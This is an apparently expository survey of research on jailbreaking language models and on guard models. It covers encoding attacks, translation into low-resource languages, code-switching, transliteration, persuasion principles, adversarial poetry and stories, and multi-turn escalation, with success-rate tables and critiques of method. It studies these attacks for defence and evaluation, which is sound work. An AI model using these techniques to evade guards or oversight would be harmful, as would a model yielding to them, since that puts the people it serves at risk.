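A guard model has to understand the same prompts as the main model, usually with less capability. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *TRACE*, published in August. They collected 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, some harmless and some using one of ten attack strategies, and had four small reasoning models respond to them. Two of these models had been edited to remove their refusals. Then 18 guard models judged the prompts, the written reasoning and the final responses.

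Wu and colleagues score the guards by F1, which combines two measures. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the earlier example of two filters, Filter A flagged 90 of 100 harmful requests and 9 of 900 harmless ones. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 90/99, or about 91%, and its F1 is about 90%. Filter B, which blocked everything, has perfect recall but 10% precision, so its F1 is 18%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a filter can't get a high score by doing well on only one of them.

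Encoding reduced the guards' performance more than any other strategy. The encoded prompts used schemes such as Base64, Caesar ciphers and the percent codes found in web addresses. The table gives each guard's F1 on the whole benchmark, then its F1 on the encoded part. Both scores are in percent, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Guard model | Prompts | Reasoning | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
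| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88 → 48 | 84 → 39 | 86 → 35 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 91 → 5 | 83 → 15 | 84 → 30 |
| Octopus 14B | 83 → 0 | 80 → 2 | 82 → 18 |
| GPTSafeGuard 20B | 87 → 15 | 80 → 4 | 81 → 8 |
| NemotronGuard 8B | 86 → 29 | 78 → 6 | 81 → 8 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 88 → 46 | 77 → 6 | 82 → 11 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 88 → 44 | 76 → 4 | 84 → 6 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 88 → 25 | 72 → 0 | 83 → 6 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 85 → 2 | 72 → 0 | 82 → 18 |
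| PolyGuard 0.5B | 84 → 2 | 66 → 38 | 69 → 42 |
| LlamaGuard-2 8B | 70 → 47 | 64 → 55 | 63 → 41 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | 73 → 55 | 63 → 2 | 66 → 3 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86 → 0 | 60 → 23 | 70 → 3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 60 → 47 | 59 → 55 | 58 → 40 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 49 → 47 | 54 → 55 | 50 → 40 |
| LlamaGuard-3 1B | 48 → 37 | 53 → 45 | 51 → 33 |
| LlamaGuard-4 12B | 67 → 49 | 51 → 9 | 63 → 16 |
| LlamaGuard-1 7B | 40 → 0 | 24 → 34 | 35 → 3 |

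Wu and colleagues single out two of the strongest guards, YuFeng-XGuard 8B and PolyGuard 8B, whose scores on encoded reasoning and responses fell to between 15% and 39%. Five of the seven guards with the best overall scores on reasoning did far worse, falling to 6% or lower.

ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard-2 score highest on encoded reasoning, but they flag a great deal of safe content. The two sizes of ShieldGemma have identical encoded scores. A guard that flagged everything would get exactly those scores if 31% of the encoded prompts, 38% of the reasoning and 25% of the responses were labeled harmful. If ShieldGemma did flag everything, none of the 18 guards achieved a higher F1 on encoded reasoning than blocking everything would. An operator might still prefer a guard with a lower score, since one that misses nearly every attack at least leaves the product usable.

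A figure of 31% would also be suspiciously low, because the encoded prompts came from a collection of unsafe requests. Three large language models assigned the labels by majority vote, and they may have failed to decode some of the prompts too. Human annotators agreed well with the labels on a random 1,000 items, but encoded prompts were probably a small part of that sample. The scores fell too far and too widely for labeling errors to be the only cause, but the exact numbers deserve some caution.

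A guard that passes an encoded prompt may have failed to read it, or may have read it and still classified it as safe. Better training on what to block could fix the second failure but not the first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to tell the two apart by training a probe to recognize harmful content from a guard's activations on plain text, then applying the probe to its activations on encoded text. They tested Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which blocked at most 2 of 100 harmful prompts in any real cipher.

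After stricter checks, the clearest evidence that the guards read prompts without blocking them came from text with invisible characters between the letters. This happened for about 8 prompts in 100 with one guard and 7 with the other. For real ciphers, the probe couldn't show whether the guards had read anything. The first analysis had wrongly suggested that Llama Guard recognized the harm in 77% of prompts in one Caesar cipher and let them all through. The model that Llama Guard was built from couldn't decode that cipher at all, so the probe must have picked up something else.

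Guard models work better when another model has already decoded the text. In their Caesar cipher test, Maskey and colleagues used Llama Guard to filter GPT-4o's inputs or its outputs. The input filter made almost no difference, and GPT-4o still recovered 93% of the harmful answers. The output filter, which saw the decoded text, cut this to 23% while leaving 91% of the harmless texts intact.

An operator can also decode the prompt before passing it to the guard. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), this raised one guard's detection of harmful Base64 prompts from 7% to 100%, on a sample of 100. The same guard detected none of 60 prompts from an attack that rearranged the request's structure, because there was nothing to decode.

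### Counting characters per token

Before a system can decode a prompt, it has to detect that the prompt is encoded. One older method measures perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts the text, but it isn't very reliable. In *DecipherGuard* (2025), a perplexity filter stopped only 28.67% of disguised prompts. In Maskey and colleagues' test, another blocked most of the harmless Caesar-cipher text but let Morse code through.

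Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a cheaper signal, which comes from the way a model splits text into tokens:

1. Before a language model reads a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. The usual kind builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of characters or fragments that appear together most often in a large body of text. Common words end up as single tokens.
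2. Encoded text contains few of these common sequences, so the tokenizer has to assemble it from short fragments.
3. The filter divides the number of characters in the prompt by the number of tokens.
4. If the result is below a set threshold, the filter flags the prompt as encoded.

The paper's example is a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokenizer turns it into 128 tokens, or about 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar shift of three letters, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or about 2.1 characters per token. The threshold for this tokenizer is 2.92 characters per token, so the filter passes the original and flags the encoded version. The check adds almost no computation because the model has to tokenize the prompt anyway.

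Zychlinski and Kainan tested the method on about 20,000 English prompts and five altered versions of each: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, reversed text, and text with numbers in place of some letters. Accuracy was between 99.1% and 99.9% across four tokenizers. They appear to have chosen the thresholds on the same prompts they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new text may be somewhat lower. The drop is probably small for similar English text, because they set only one threshold per tokenizer and used so many prompts.

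Other kinds of text are a bigger concern. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also produce few characters per token, and Zychlinski and Kainan need a second tokenizer to recognize them. They don't test encoded text in either language. A Welsh prompt might also fall below the threshold, since tokenizers are trained on much less Welsh than English. For prompts that mix plain and encoded text, Zychlinski and Kainan suggest checking a few tokens at a time, but they give only one example to support this.

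The filter can't detect prompts disguised in ordinary words. A story about a retired baker has a normal number of characters per token, and so does a fluent translation into a major language. A code that replaced each letter with a common word would probably pass too.

The filter also cannot distinguish harmful encoded messages from harmless ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs encoded attacks with harmless requests that look similar, such as decoding a Base64 message that says "Hello World", asking why web addresses contain "%20", or checking on an order whose number is a code. Students also ask for help with cipher exercises. An operator who blocks everything the filter flags will turn away many of these people, along with programmers debugging encoded data. Sending flagged text to a decoder and then to a guard model would let most of them through, if the decoder supports the encoding.

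## Experiments with prompts in other languages

Anyone can use a free online translator to put a harmful request into Zulu. An operator can't respond by blocking Zulu, because its speakers also want help with recipes and homework. The safeguards have to work well enough in Zulu to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful prompts into low-resource languages and sent them to GPT-4. The attack had a success rate of 79%, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages, according to the literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026). Mismatched generalization explains this well, since GPT-4's refusal training probably included very little text in languages such as Zulu.

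Translation alone is much less effective against later commercial models. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) sent 47 harmful prompts in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu to seven models from five developers. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time in any language. Its highest rate was 17.4% in isiZulu, or about eight replies.

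In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in seven African languages, using translations that native speakers had corrected. Their judge sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and "deflections", which neither refuse nor answer, usually because the model seems not to have understood. The table compares the percentages for English with the average for six African languages.

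| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Deflections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3 | 90.7 → 83.1 | 3.5 → 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4 | 76.0 → 53.6 | 21.9 → 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5 | 80.7 → 79.9 | 8.4 → 12.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6 | 81.0 → 43.4 | 5.0 → 24.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 → 18.5 | 83.0 → 61.1 | 5.6 → 20.4 |
| Average of 16 models | 15.8 → 17.2 | 78.1 → 62.7 | 6.1 → 20.1 |

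On average, refusals fell by 15 points but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model than Opus, is a worrying exception. The absolute rates are probably higher than ordinary harmful requests would produce, because Akinode and colleagues filtered the largest part of their collection to remove prompts that GPT-5.2 trivially refused.

Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack would have shown a rise from 22% to 37%. Some studies count this way, which helps explain why their results look much worse.

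### One model, very different results

Llama 3.1 8B appears in several of these studies. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report a 100% attack success rate against it in Yoruba. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports at most 8 unsafe replies to 75 prompts in each of five non-English languages, including Yoruba, and none in English.

The two studies used different prompts and also measured success differently. Ifebi and colleagues counted a reply as a success unless the guard model WildGuard classified it as a refusal. They excluded replies that were very short or in the wrong language, but a fluent reply that didn't answer the prompt would still count.

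*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5 14B failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Not every failure to refuse produced a harmful reply, and in Belarusian only 16% of replies were harmful. The model clearly stopped refusing most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, but it is much less clear how many of its replies would have helped an attacker.

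### Four ways to change the language

Most multilingual tests only translate the whole prompt. *Minionese*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares four ways of changing a prompt across 18 languages. Ifebi and colleagues sorted the languages into four tiers by how much training text exists, from English and Spanish in Tier 1 to Yoruba, Zulu and Guaraní in Tier 4. They started with 385 harmful prompts, wrote a harmless counterpart to each, and tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

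Standard translation puts the whole prompt into another language. Jailbreaks using this method succeeded more often in lower-resource languages. On Llama, the success rate averaged about 8% in Tier 1 and over 70% in Tiers 3 and 4. The rate for Swahili was unusually high for its tier, at 96% on Qwen and 95% on Aya, a model built for multilingual use.

**Code-switching** mixes languages, as in "How do I pobi bara?", where the last two words are Welsh for "bake bread". Ifebi and colleagues translated only the words that made a prompt harmful and left the rest in English. This worked moderately well at every tier. In Zulu it succeeded 62% of the time on Aya and 85% on Llama.

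Transliteration keeps the language but changes the script, so the Russian "Как испечь хлеб?" ("How to bake bread?") becomes "Kak ispech khleb?" On Llama, jailbreak success reached 99% for Korean and Hindi and 97% for Chinese, but was near zero for several languages that already use Latin letters. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that script matters more than resources. The near-zero rates are odd, however, because transliteration should barely change text already in Latin letters. For Scottish Gaelic, Qwen's rate fell from 90% under standard translation to 0%. A fault in the conversion seems at least as likely an explanation as a sudden improvement in safety.

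**Translationese** is the slightly unnatural language that translation produces. To create it, Ifebi and colleagues translated each prompt into the target language, back into English, and into the target language again. The attack success rate rose from 14% to 51% against Aya in Korean, and from 15% to 48% against Llama in Hindi. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that the new phrasing weakens the model's detection of harm. Another possibility is that three rounds of machine translation removed some of the harm from the prompts, in which case the model was right not to refuse.

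All three models changed sharply between Tiers 2 and 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and attack in Tier 2, but in only 31% of those in Tier 3. A developer who tested only Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese would have had little warning of how the models would behave in Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili.

### When the safer language is easier to attack

A jailbreak can work only if the model understands it. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) compared plain translated requests with two jailbreaks on six models in ten languages. One jailbreak rewrote the request as a formula in formal logic. The other put the request in a template of rules against refusing, which earlier researchers had optimized for GPT-4o.

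The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to 200 requests from the standard HarmBench collection in English and Telugu, an Indian language that the study classes as low-resource.

| Model | Plain, English / Telugu | Logic, English / Telugu | Template, English / Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 / 35.5 | 59.5 / 27.5 | 99.5 / 71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 / 50 | 74 / 40 | 94.5 / 60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 / 49.5 | 66.5 / 27 | 47.5 / 81.5 |
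| GPT-4o | 4 / 4 | 61 / 54.5 | 15 / 38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 / 2.5 | 6 / 6 | 0 / 16 |

With plain requests, the three open models in the table were far safer in English than in the other languages. With the logic attack, they were less safe in English. In Telugu, the attack even produced a lower unsafe rate than plain requests did. Atil and colleagues tentatively suggest that models interpret formulas and tricks better in languages they handle well, and that their safety training doesn't cover such prompts. The study also doesn't count garbled replies as unsafe, which lowers the rates for languages a model handles badly.

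The results with the template don't fully fit this explanation. The template reversed the order for the two smaller models, but Llama 70B, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 were all safer in English. Sonnet usually noticed the trick in English and refused, but it gave unsafe replies 44% of the time in Turkish and 47.5% in Swahili. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies 15% of the time in English and 82% in Bengali. Knowing a language well can help a model follow an attack or recognize one, and which effect is larger depends on the model and the attack.

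So how vulnerable languages are to plain requests, relative to each other, doesn't predict how they rank under attack. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* summarizes this study as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to both jailbreaks, but this summary omits the reversal in the ranking.

### Longer conversations and human translators

Marx and Dunaiski had much more success when they spread a request over several messages. They took 55 English conversations in which people had jailbroken models, translated them with Google Translate, and replayed them message by message as a static attack.

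They then gave the opening messages to native speakers, who corrected the language and continued the conversation as they saw fit, for up to ten messages. Each language had three testers, except Swahili, which had one. The table gives the percentage of conversations that produced harmful content.

| Language | Automated | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 | +20.0 |
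| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 | +12.3 |

Marx and Dunaiski report an overall rise from 59.8% to 75.8%. The first figure is the plain average of the five automated rates. The same average of the human rates is 72.1%, so the comparable rise is about 12 points.

They conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. To measure it, they translated each prompt back into English and compared the result with the original. Afrikaans scored best and isiXhosa worst. Quality correlated strongly with success (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the measure). The models also wrote more gibberish in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which suggests that poor translations made the prompts hard to follow. The low automated rates for these languages are therefore weak evidence of safety.

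But success in English rose by 15 points, more than in isiXhosa or isiZulu, and nobody had translated the English prompts. Unlike the automated test, the human testers could adapt to the model's replies, which probably explains much of the improvement in every language. The comparison also favors the humans because they attacked only three of the seven models, and not Claude 3.5 Haiku, which resisted the automated attack best.

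Success rates varied widely between testers. In isiZulu, one tester succeeded in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. With so few testers, a difference between two languages may be due to differences between the people testing them.

### What happens inside the model

A model may comply with a harmful request in Hausa because it doesn't detect the harm, or because detecting the harm doesn't trigger a refusal. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in the activations of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

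Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in a model's activations. To estimate it, Oppong and colleagues took the average activations for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. Call the result *e*. They did the same in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili to get *t*, and calculated how much of the English signal was present:

retained signal = (*e* · *t*) / (*e* · *e*) × 100%

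The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the idea. If *e* is (10, 0) and *t* is (1, 6), the retained signal is 10/100, or 10%. In this example, the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts in the second language, but mostly in a direction unrelated to the English signal.

The reported results cover three models in four languages. In 11 of the 12 combinations, less than 10% of the English signal remained, and in several the value was negative. The exception was Llama with Swahili prompts, where about 27% remained.

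This is a correlation, and the models may simply have understood the prompts badly. Native speakers who read the replies found repetition, invented content and corrupted Amharic script. But they also found that Mistral answered one harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, which poor comprehension can't explain.

Ivanova also added the English refusal direction to the activations of Qwen2.5 14B, which cut the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model can therefore refuse in Bashkir and Tajik, but the prompts alone usually don't trigger a refusal. Directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had little effect in any language, which fits the finding that harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated in those two languages.

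Ifebi and colleagues trained probes to detect harmful prompts from the models' activations. The probes worked well through Tier 3, even where the models usually complied, but were close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. If this pattern holds, more refusal training might be enough for a language like Turkish, while models would first need to understand Yoruba better. But the evidence is still patchy. Ifebi and colleagues found Swahili unusually weak in all three of their models, including a Llama, whereas it was the only language that did well in the Llama that Oppong and colleagues tested.

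### Judges who can't read the answer

An automated judge can struggle with the same languages as the model it is judging. Akinode and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-4.1, against native speakers of six languages. Three speakers per language labeled 250 replies, and the majority label served as the reference. GPT-4.1 agreed with it 80% of the time in Swahili, 70% in Hausa, 66% in Chichewa, 61% in Yoruba, 58% in Igbo and 57% in Amharic. Its overall agreement was 65%, and newer judges did only slightly better, with 68% for Claude Opus 5 and 70% for Gemini 3.5.

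The errors may also make models look safer than they are. The native speakers judged 26% of GPT-5.2's replies and 47% of GPT-4o's to be harmful, while GPT-4.1 had judged 9% and 24% to be harmful on the full set of prompts. The speakers saw only 50 prompts per model and language, and those prompts may have been harder, but they found a higher rate than GPT-4.1 did for all five models they checked.

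Researchers disagree about whether to translate replies before judging them. Ifebi and colleagues translated them into English because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages. Atil and colleagues found in early tests that their judge, GPT-4o, did better with the original replies. They also had native speakers label 100 replies in each language except Swahili, for which they hadn't found a speaker. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between labelers ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.86 in English, so human labels aren't a perfect reference either.

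*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test by government bodies, led by Singapore's AI safety institute with partners including Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The group tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2, both now old, in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili, with human reviewers for each. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks.

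Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five categories. Most results come from a single run with few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

The reviewers' notes are more useful than the scores for designing an automated judge. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided refusing directly, which would be impolite, so a program that searches for phrases like "I can't help" could miss these refusals. In several other languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. Such a program could count the warning as a refusal. The institutes conclude that an automated judge is a promising baseline but people still need to check it.

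### Harms that translation leaves out

Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms its writers thought of. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) criticizes translated benchmarks for this and instead defines 25 types of harm for each country, based on that country's institutions, online platforms and laws. For instance, a test about exam fraud should mention the exams that students in that country take.

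A large set of prompts can still cover few languages. M-ALERT has 75,000 prompts but covers only five high-resource European languages, as *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) points out. MultiJail includes low-resource languages, but *BabelSafe* (2026) describes it as 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages.

To measure the effect of local detail, Akinode and colleagues had native speakers adapt 100 harmful prompts from an English benchmark to African settings, then compared these with direct translations. In Swahili, the rate of harmful answers rose from 0% with direct translations to 11% with the adapted prompts for GPT-5.2, and from 1% to 6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

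The adapted prompts also worked better in English, where harmful answers rose from 1% to 7% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 11% for Opus. The setting therefore seems to matter regardless of language. The models may have less information about African institutions and scams, or the extra detail may make a request look more legitimate. It's hard to say which, because the adapted prompts were more detailed than the originals and not strictly equivalent.

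Oppong and colleagues also compared literal translations with versions that native speakers had rewritten for local use. The two versions looked very similar inside the models, and neither carried much of the English signal. Rewriting usually weakened the remaining signal in Hausa and Twi but strengthened it in Amharic on Qwen. Local detail doesn't reliably make a prompt more dangerous, but it is worth testing because real users will include it.

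Experiments that translate harmful prompts need to translate harmless ones too. Akinode and colleagues included 100 harmless prompts that resembled the harmful ones. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of them in English and between 45% and 68% in the African languages. Some of the refusals that disappear in translation were therefore unnecessary refusals of harmless prompts.

### Guard models trained on more languages

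Guard models have at least as much trouble with unfamiliar languages as the models they protect. *Benchmarking LLM Guardrails in Handling Multilingual Toxicity* (2024) found that mixing languages lowered guard models' detection rates. In *AfriGuard* (2026), Azime, Alabi and colleagues tested newer guard models on about 1,000 prompts in each of ten African languages, with native speakers labeling each prompt safe or unsafe.

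Nearly half of the guards had an F1 score of 53.1% or less. The test contained roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe prompts, so random guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harmful prompts, while the others more often flagged safe ones.

General-purpose models did better than these dedicated guard models. The best open one, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with extra training on African languages, scored 90.6%. This suggests that the guards' main weakness is handling the languages, since a model trained on them could do the job without being built as a guard.

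Training a guard on the right languages also helps. Azime and colleagues trained one with only 270 million parameters and report that it competes with models up to 30 times larger. This result is less impressive because the guard they compare it with, ShieldGemma 9B, averaged just 53.1%. Still, a model this small takes little compute to run on every message. They also trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small general model, on example prompts with suitable answers and refusals. Its score at telling safe from unsafe prompts in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%.

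Atil and colleagues tested a small multilingual classifier for detecting unsafe replies. After training on one model's replies to plain requests, it recognized unsafe replies to both jailbreaks fairly well, with F1 scores up to 0.89. On other models' replies to plain requests, its best F1 score was 0.68, and nearly half of the replies it flagged were safe.

Azime and colleagues' small guard still did better in English than in the African languages, even though they had trained it on both. Their training and test prompts describe different scenarios, but Grok 3 wrote them all and Google Translate translated them, so prompts from real users could be harder. The test also consists only of direct requests, so it doesn't show how the guard would handle code-switching, transliteration or a conversation that a native speaker adapts as it goes along.

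## Experiments with stories, roles and persuasion

Jailbreaks that use stories, roles or persuasion contain nothing for a filter to decode or translate, so the filter has to assess either what the user intends or what someone could do with the answer. The model has to make the same assessment, under the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues described.

### Persuasion

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the psychologist Robert Cialdini tested whether his seven principles of persuasion make GPT-4o mini more likely to comply with objectionable requests. In their preliminary study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), they asked the model to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. Across 28,000 conversations, it complied 33.4% of the time without persuasion and 72.1% with it.

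In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked each model how to make six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt that didn't. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The table gives compliance in percent.

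| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert who makes the request | 25 | 35 |
| Commitment | An easier, related request first | 47 | 83 |
| Liking | Praise | 19 | 26 |
| Reciprocity | A favor done for the model | 24 | 31 |
| Scarcity | Time pressure | 54 | 63 |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 57 | 76 |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23 | 45 |
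| All seven | | 35.3 | 51.3 |

Compliance rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant.

Compliance started at 35% because Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models refused only some of the time, which left room for persuasion to make a difference. The results therefore don't show that persuasion would work on requests that models almost always refuse. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the figures also count compliance "in some capacity", so they include partial answers that left out quantities or temperatures.

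Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although the models and substances were the same. Some control prompts already gave the request a plausible setting, such as university coursework, and incidental details like this may affect compliance more than most of the seven persuasion principles.

Commitment had by far the largest effect, but its control wasn't closely matched. In the published example, the control is a single question, while the persuasive version first gets the model to answer an easier question on a similar subject. For example, a user might ask for flatbread before asking for a loaf. The model may comply because it has a similar answer to copy, not because of anything like a wish to be consistent. For reciprocity, the two versions of the example differed only in how much trouble the user had taken, and the effect was 7 points. Meincke and colleagues warn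 against ranking the principles because the wording made such a difference.

Persuasion raised compliance by about 39 points in the preliminary study and 16 in the main one. Newer models seem harder to persuade, but the requests also changed, so the difference between these figures isn't a clean measure of progress. The reasoning models sometimes flagged the tactic, and one wrote that the user was trying to "butter me up". Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance fell sharply when this happened, so they made their cues subtler. A crude attempt that fails on a new model is therefore weak evidence that a subtle one would fail.

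Meincke and colleagues suspect that flattery and other persuasion techniques work on models because models learn from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favors. This explanation fits the finding that telling a model about a survey of people made it more likely to comply, while telling it about a survey of AIs had no effect.

### Poems and stories

In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent each poem once, with no follow-up, to 25 models from nine developers. They published none of the harmful poems, but they included a harmless stand-in that describes a baker's oven and asks how to make a layer cake.

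Researchers wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and got unsafe replies 62% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe replies to all 20, and GPT-5 nano to none. They then used DeepSeek-R1 to convert 1,200 harmful prompts from an MLCommons benchmark into verse. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies to the original prompts and to the converted poems.

| Developer | Prose | Poems |
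|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9 | 72.0 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9 | 70.7 |
| Google | 8.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen | 6.3 | 62.2 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| All 25 models | 8.1 | 43.1 |

The converted poems are the better evidence because each has a prose version for comparison. The study gives no prose results for the handwritten poems, and Bisconti and colleagues may have picked them from a larger set, since a caption calls them the "Top 20". The two sets also covered different requests. The gap between 62% and 43% therefore doesn't show that people write more effective poems than software does.

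"Universal" overstates these results. More than half of the replies to converted poems were safe, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe replies to poems (0.6%) than to prose (2.3%).

Three open models, all of which were also among the models tested, judged each reply, and the majority decided whether it was unsafe. Human annotators labeled 600 of the replies and agreed strongly with the judges. But the rules counted "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe even if the reply gave no instructions, so some of these replies may have agreed to help without providing anything useful. Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with their remark that such judges tend to overcount harmful replies.

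Bisconti and colleagues noticed that smaller models often resisted the handwritten poems better, and suggested that these models may fail to work out the metaphors. The evidence for this pattern is mixed. GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and the full GPT-5 differed by only one or two replies out of 20. The same order held for those three with the 1,200 converted poems, but it reversed for OpenAI's two open models. The 20-billion-parameter model gave unsafe replies 23% of the time, compared with 9% for the 120-billion-parameter model.

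A model that refuses harmful requests written as poems may still answer them in stories. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, placed requests in 40 short science-fiction stories and got unsafe replies 71.3% of the time from 26 models. OpenAI's GPT-5 models had given unsafe replies to at most 10% of the handwritten poems, but every OpenAI model did so for at least 35% of the stories. However, the stories already contained some harmful material, so a reply could be labelled unsafe partly for repeating it. An attacker who must already have that information to write the story also gains less from the answer.

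*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, April 2026) extended the test to five literary and scholarly styles and 31 models. The models gave unsafe replies to 3.8% of the plain prompts and 37% to 65% of the rewritten ones, depending on the style. Anthropic's models again did best, at 17%, compared with about 42% for OpenAI's. Training models to refuse harmful poems would therefore fix only part of the problem. Even within poetry there may be no single feature to train against, since *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) attributes the harmful replies to an accumulation of stylistic oddities and substituted words.

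Galisai and colleagues conclude that refusals depend too much on familiar wording. That's plausible, but all three studies tested only harmful requests. Haiku 4.5 may have recognized the harm in the poems, or it may have refused strange poems in general, much as Llama refused nearly every request written in look-alike letters in Zhang, Xu and colleagues' study. Bisconti and colleagues suspected something similar about the stories, because models that refused rarely identified what was harmful.

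### Escalation over several messages

In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and moves toward the forbidden request. Suppose bread recipes are still forbidden. A user asks about life in a medieval village, then about the baker's morning, then why he left the dough overnight. The last message is "Could you put those steps in order and add amounts?" It doesn't mention bread, dough or baking. A filter that reads one message at a time cannot identify which steps the user means, but the model has the whole conversation and can write the recipe. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) describes Crescendo, a well-known attack that works this way.

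Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, had four reasoning models try to persuade nine other models to answer 70 harmful requests in ten-turn conversations. Their headline success rate of 97% counts a request as a success if any pairing of attacker and target produced a reply with the highest harm score. For individual targets, the share of requests that drew such a reply ranged from 2.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. When the researchers sent the requests directly, no target gave such a reply to more than 4.3% of them.

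Persistence alone probably doesn't explain the difference, even though ten turns also give an attacker ten chances. When Hagendorff and colleagues used a model without extended reasoning as the attacker, only 4 of 900 replies reached the highest score. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, tested other attacks and found that success depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the conversation than on its length or the number of queries. Comparing success rates between studies is risky because researchers use different requests, turn limits, judges and stopping rules, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) avoids such comparisons.

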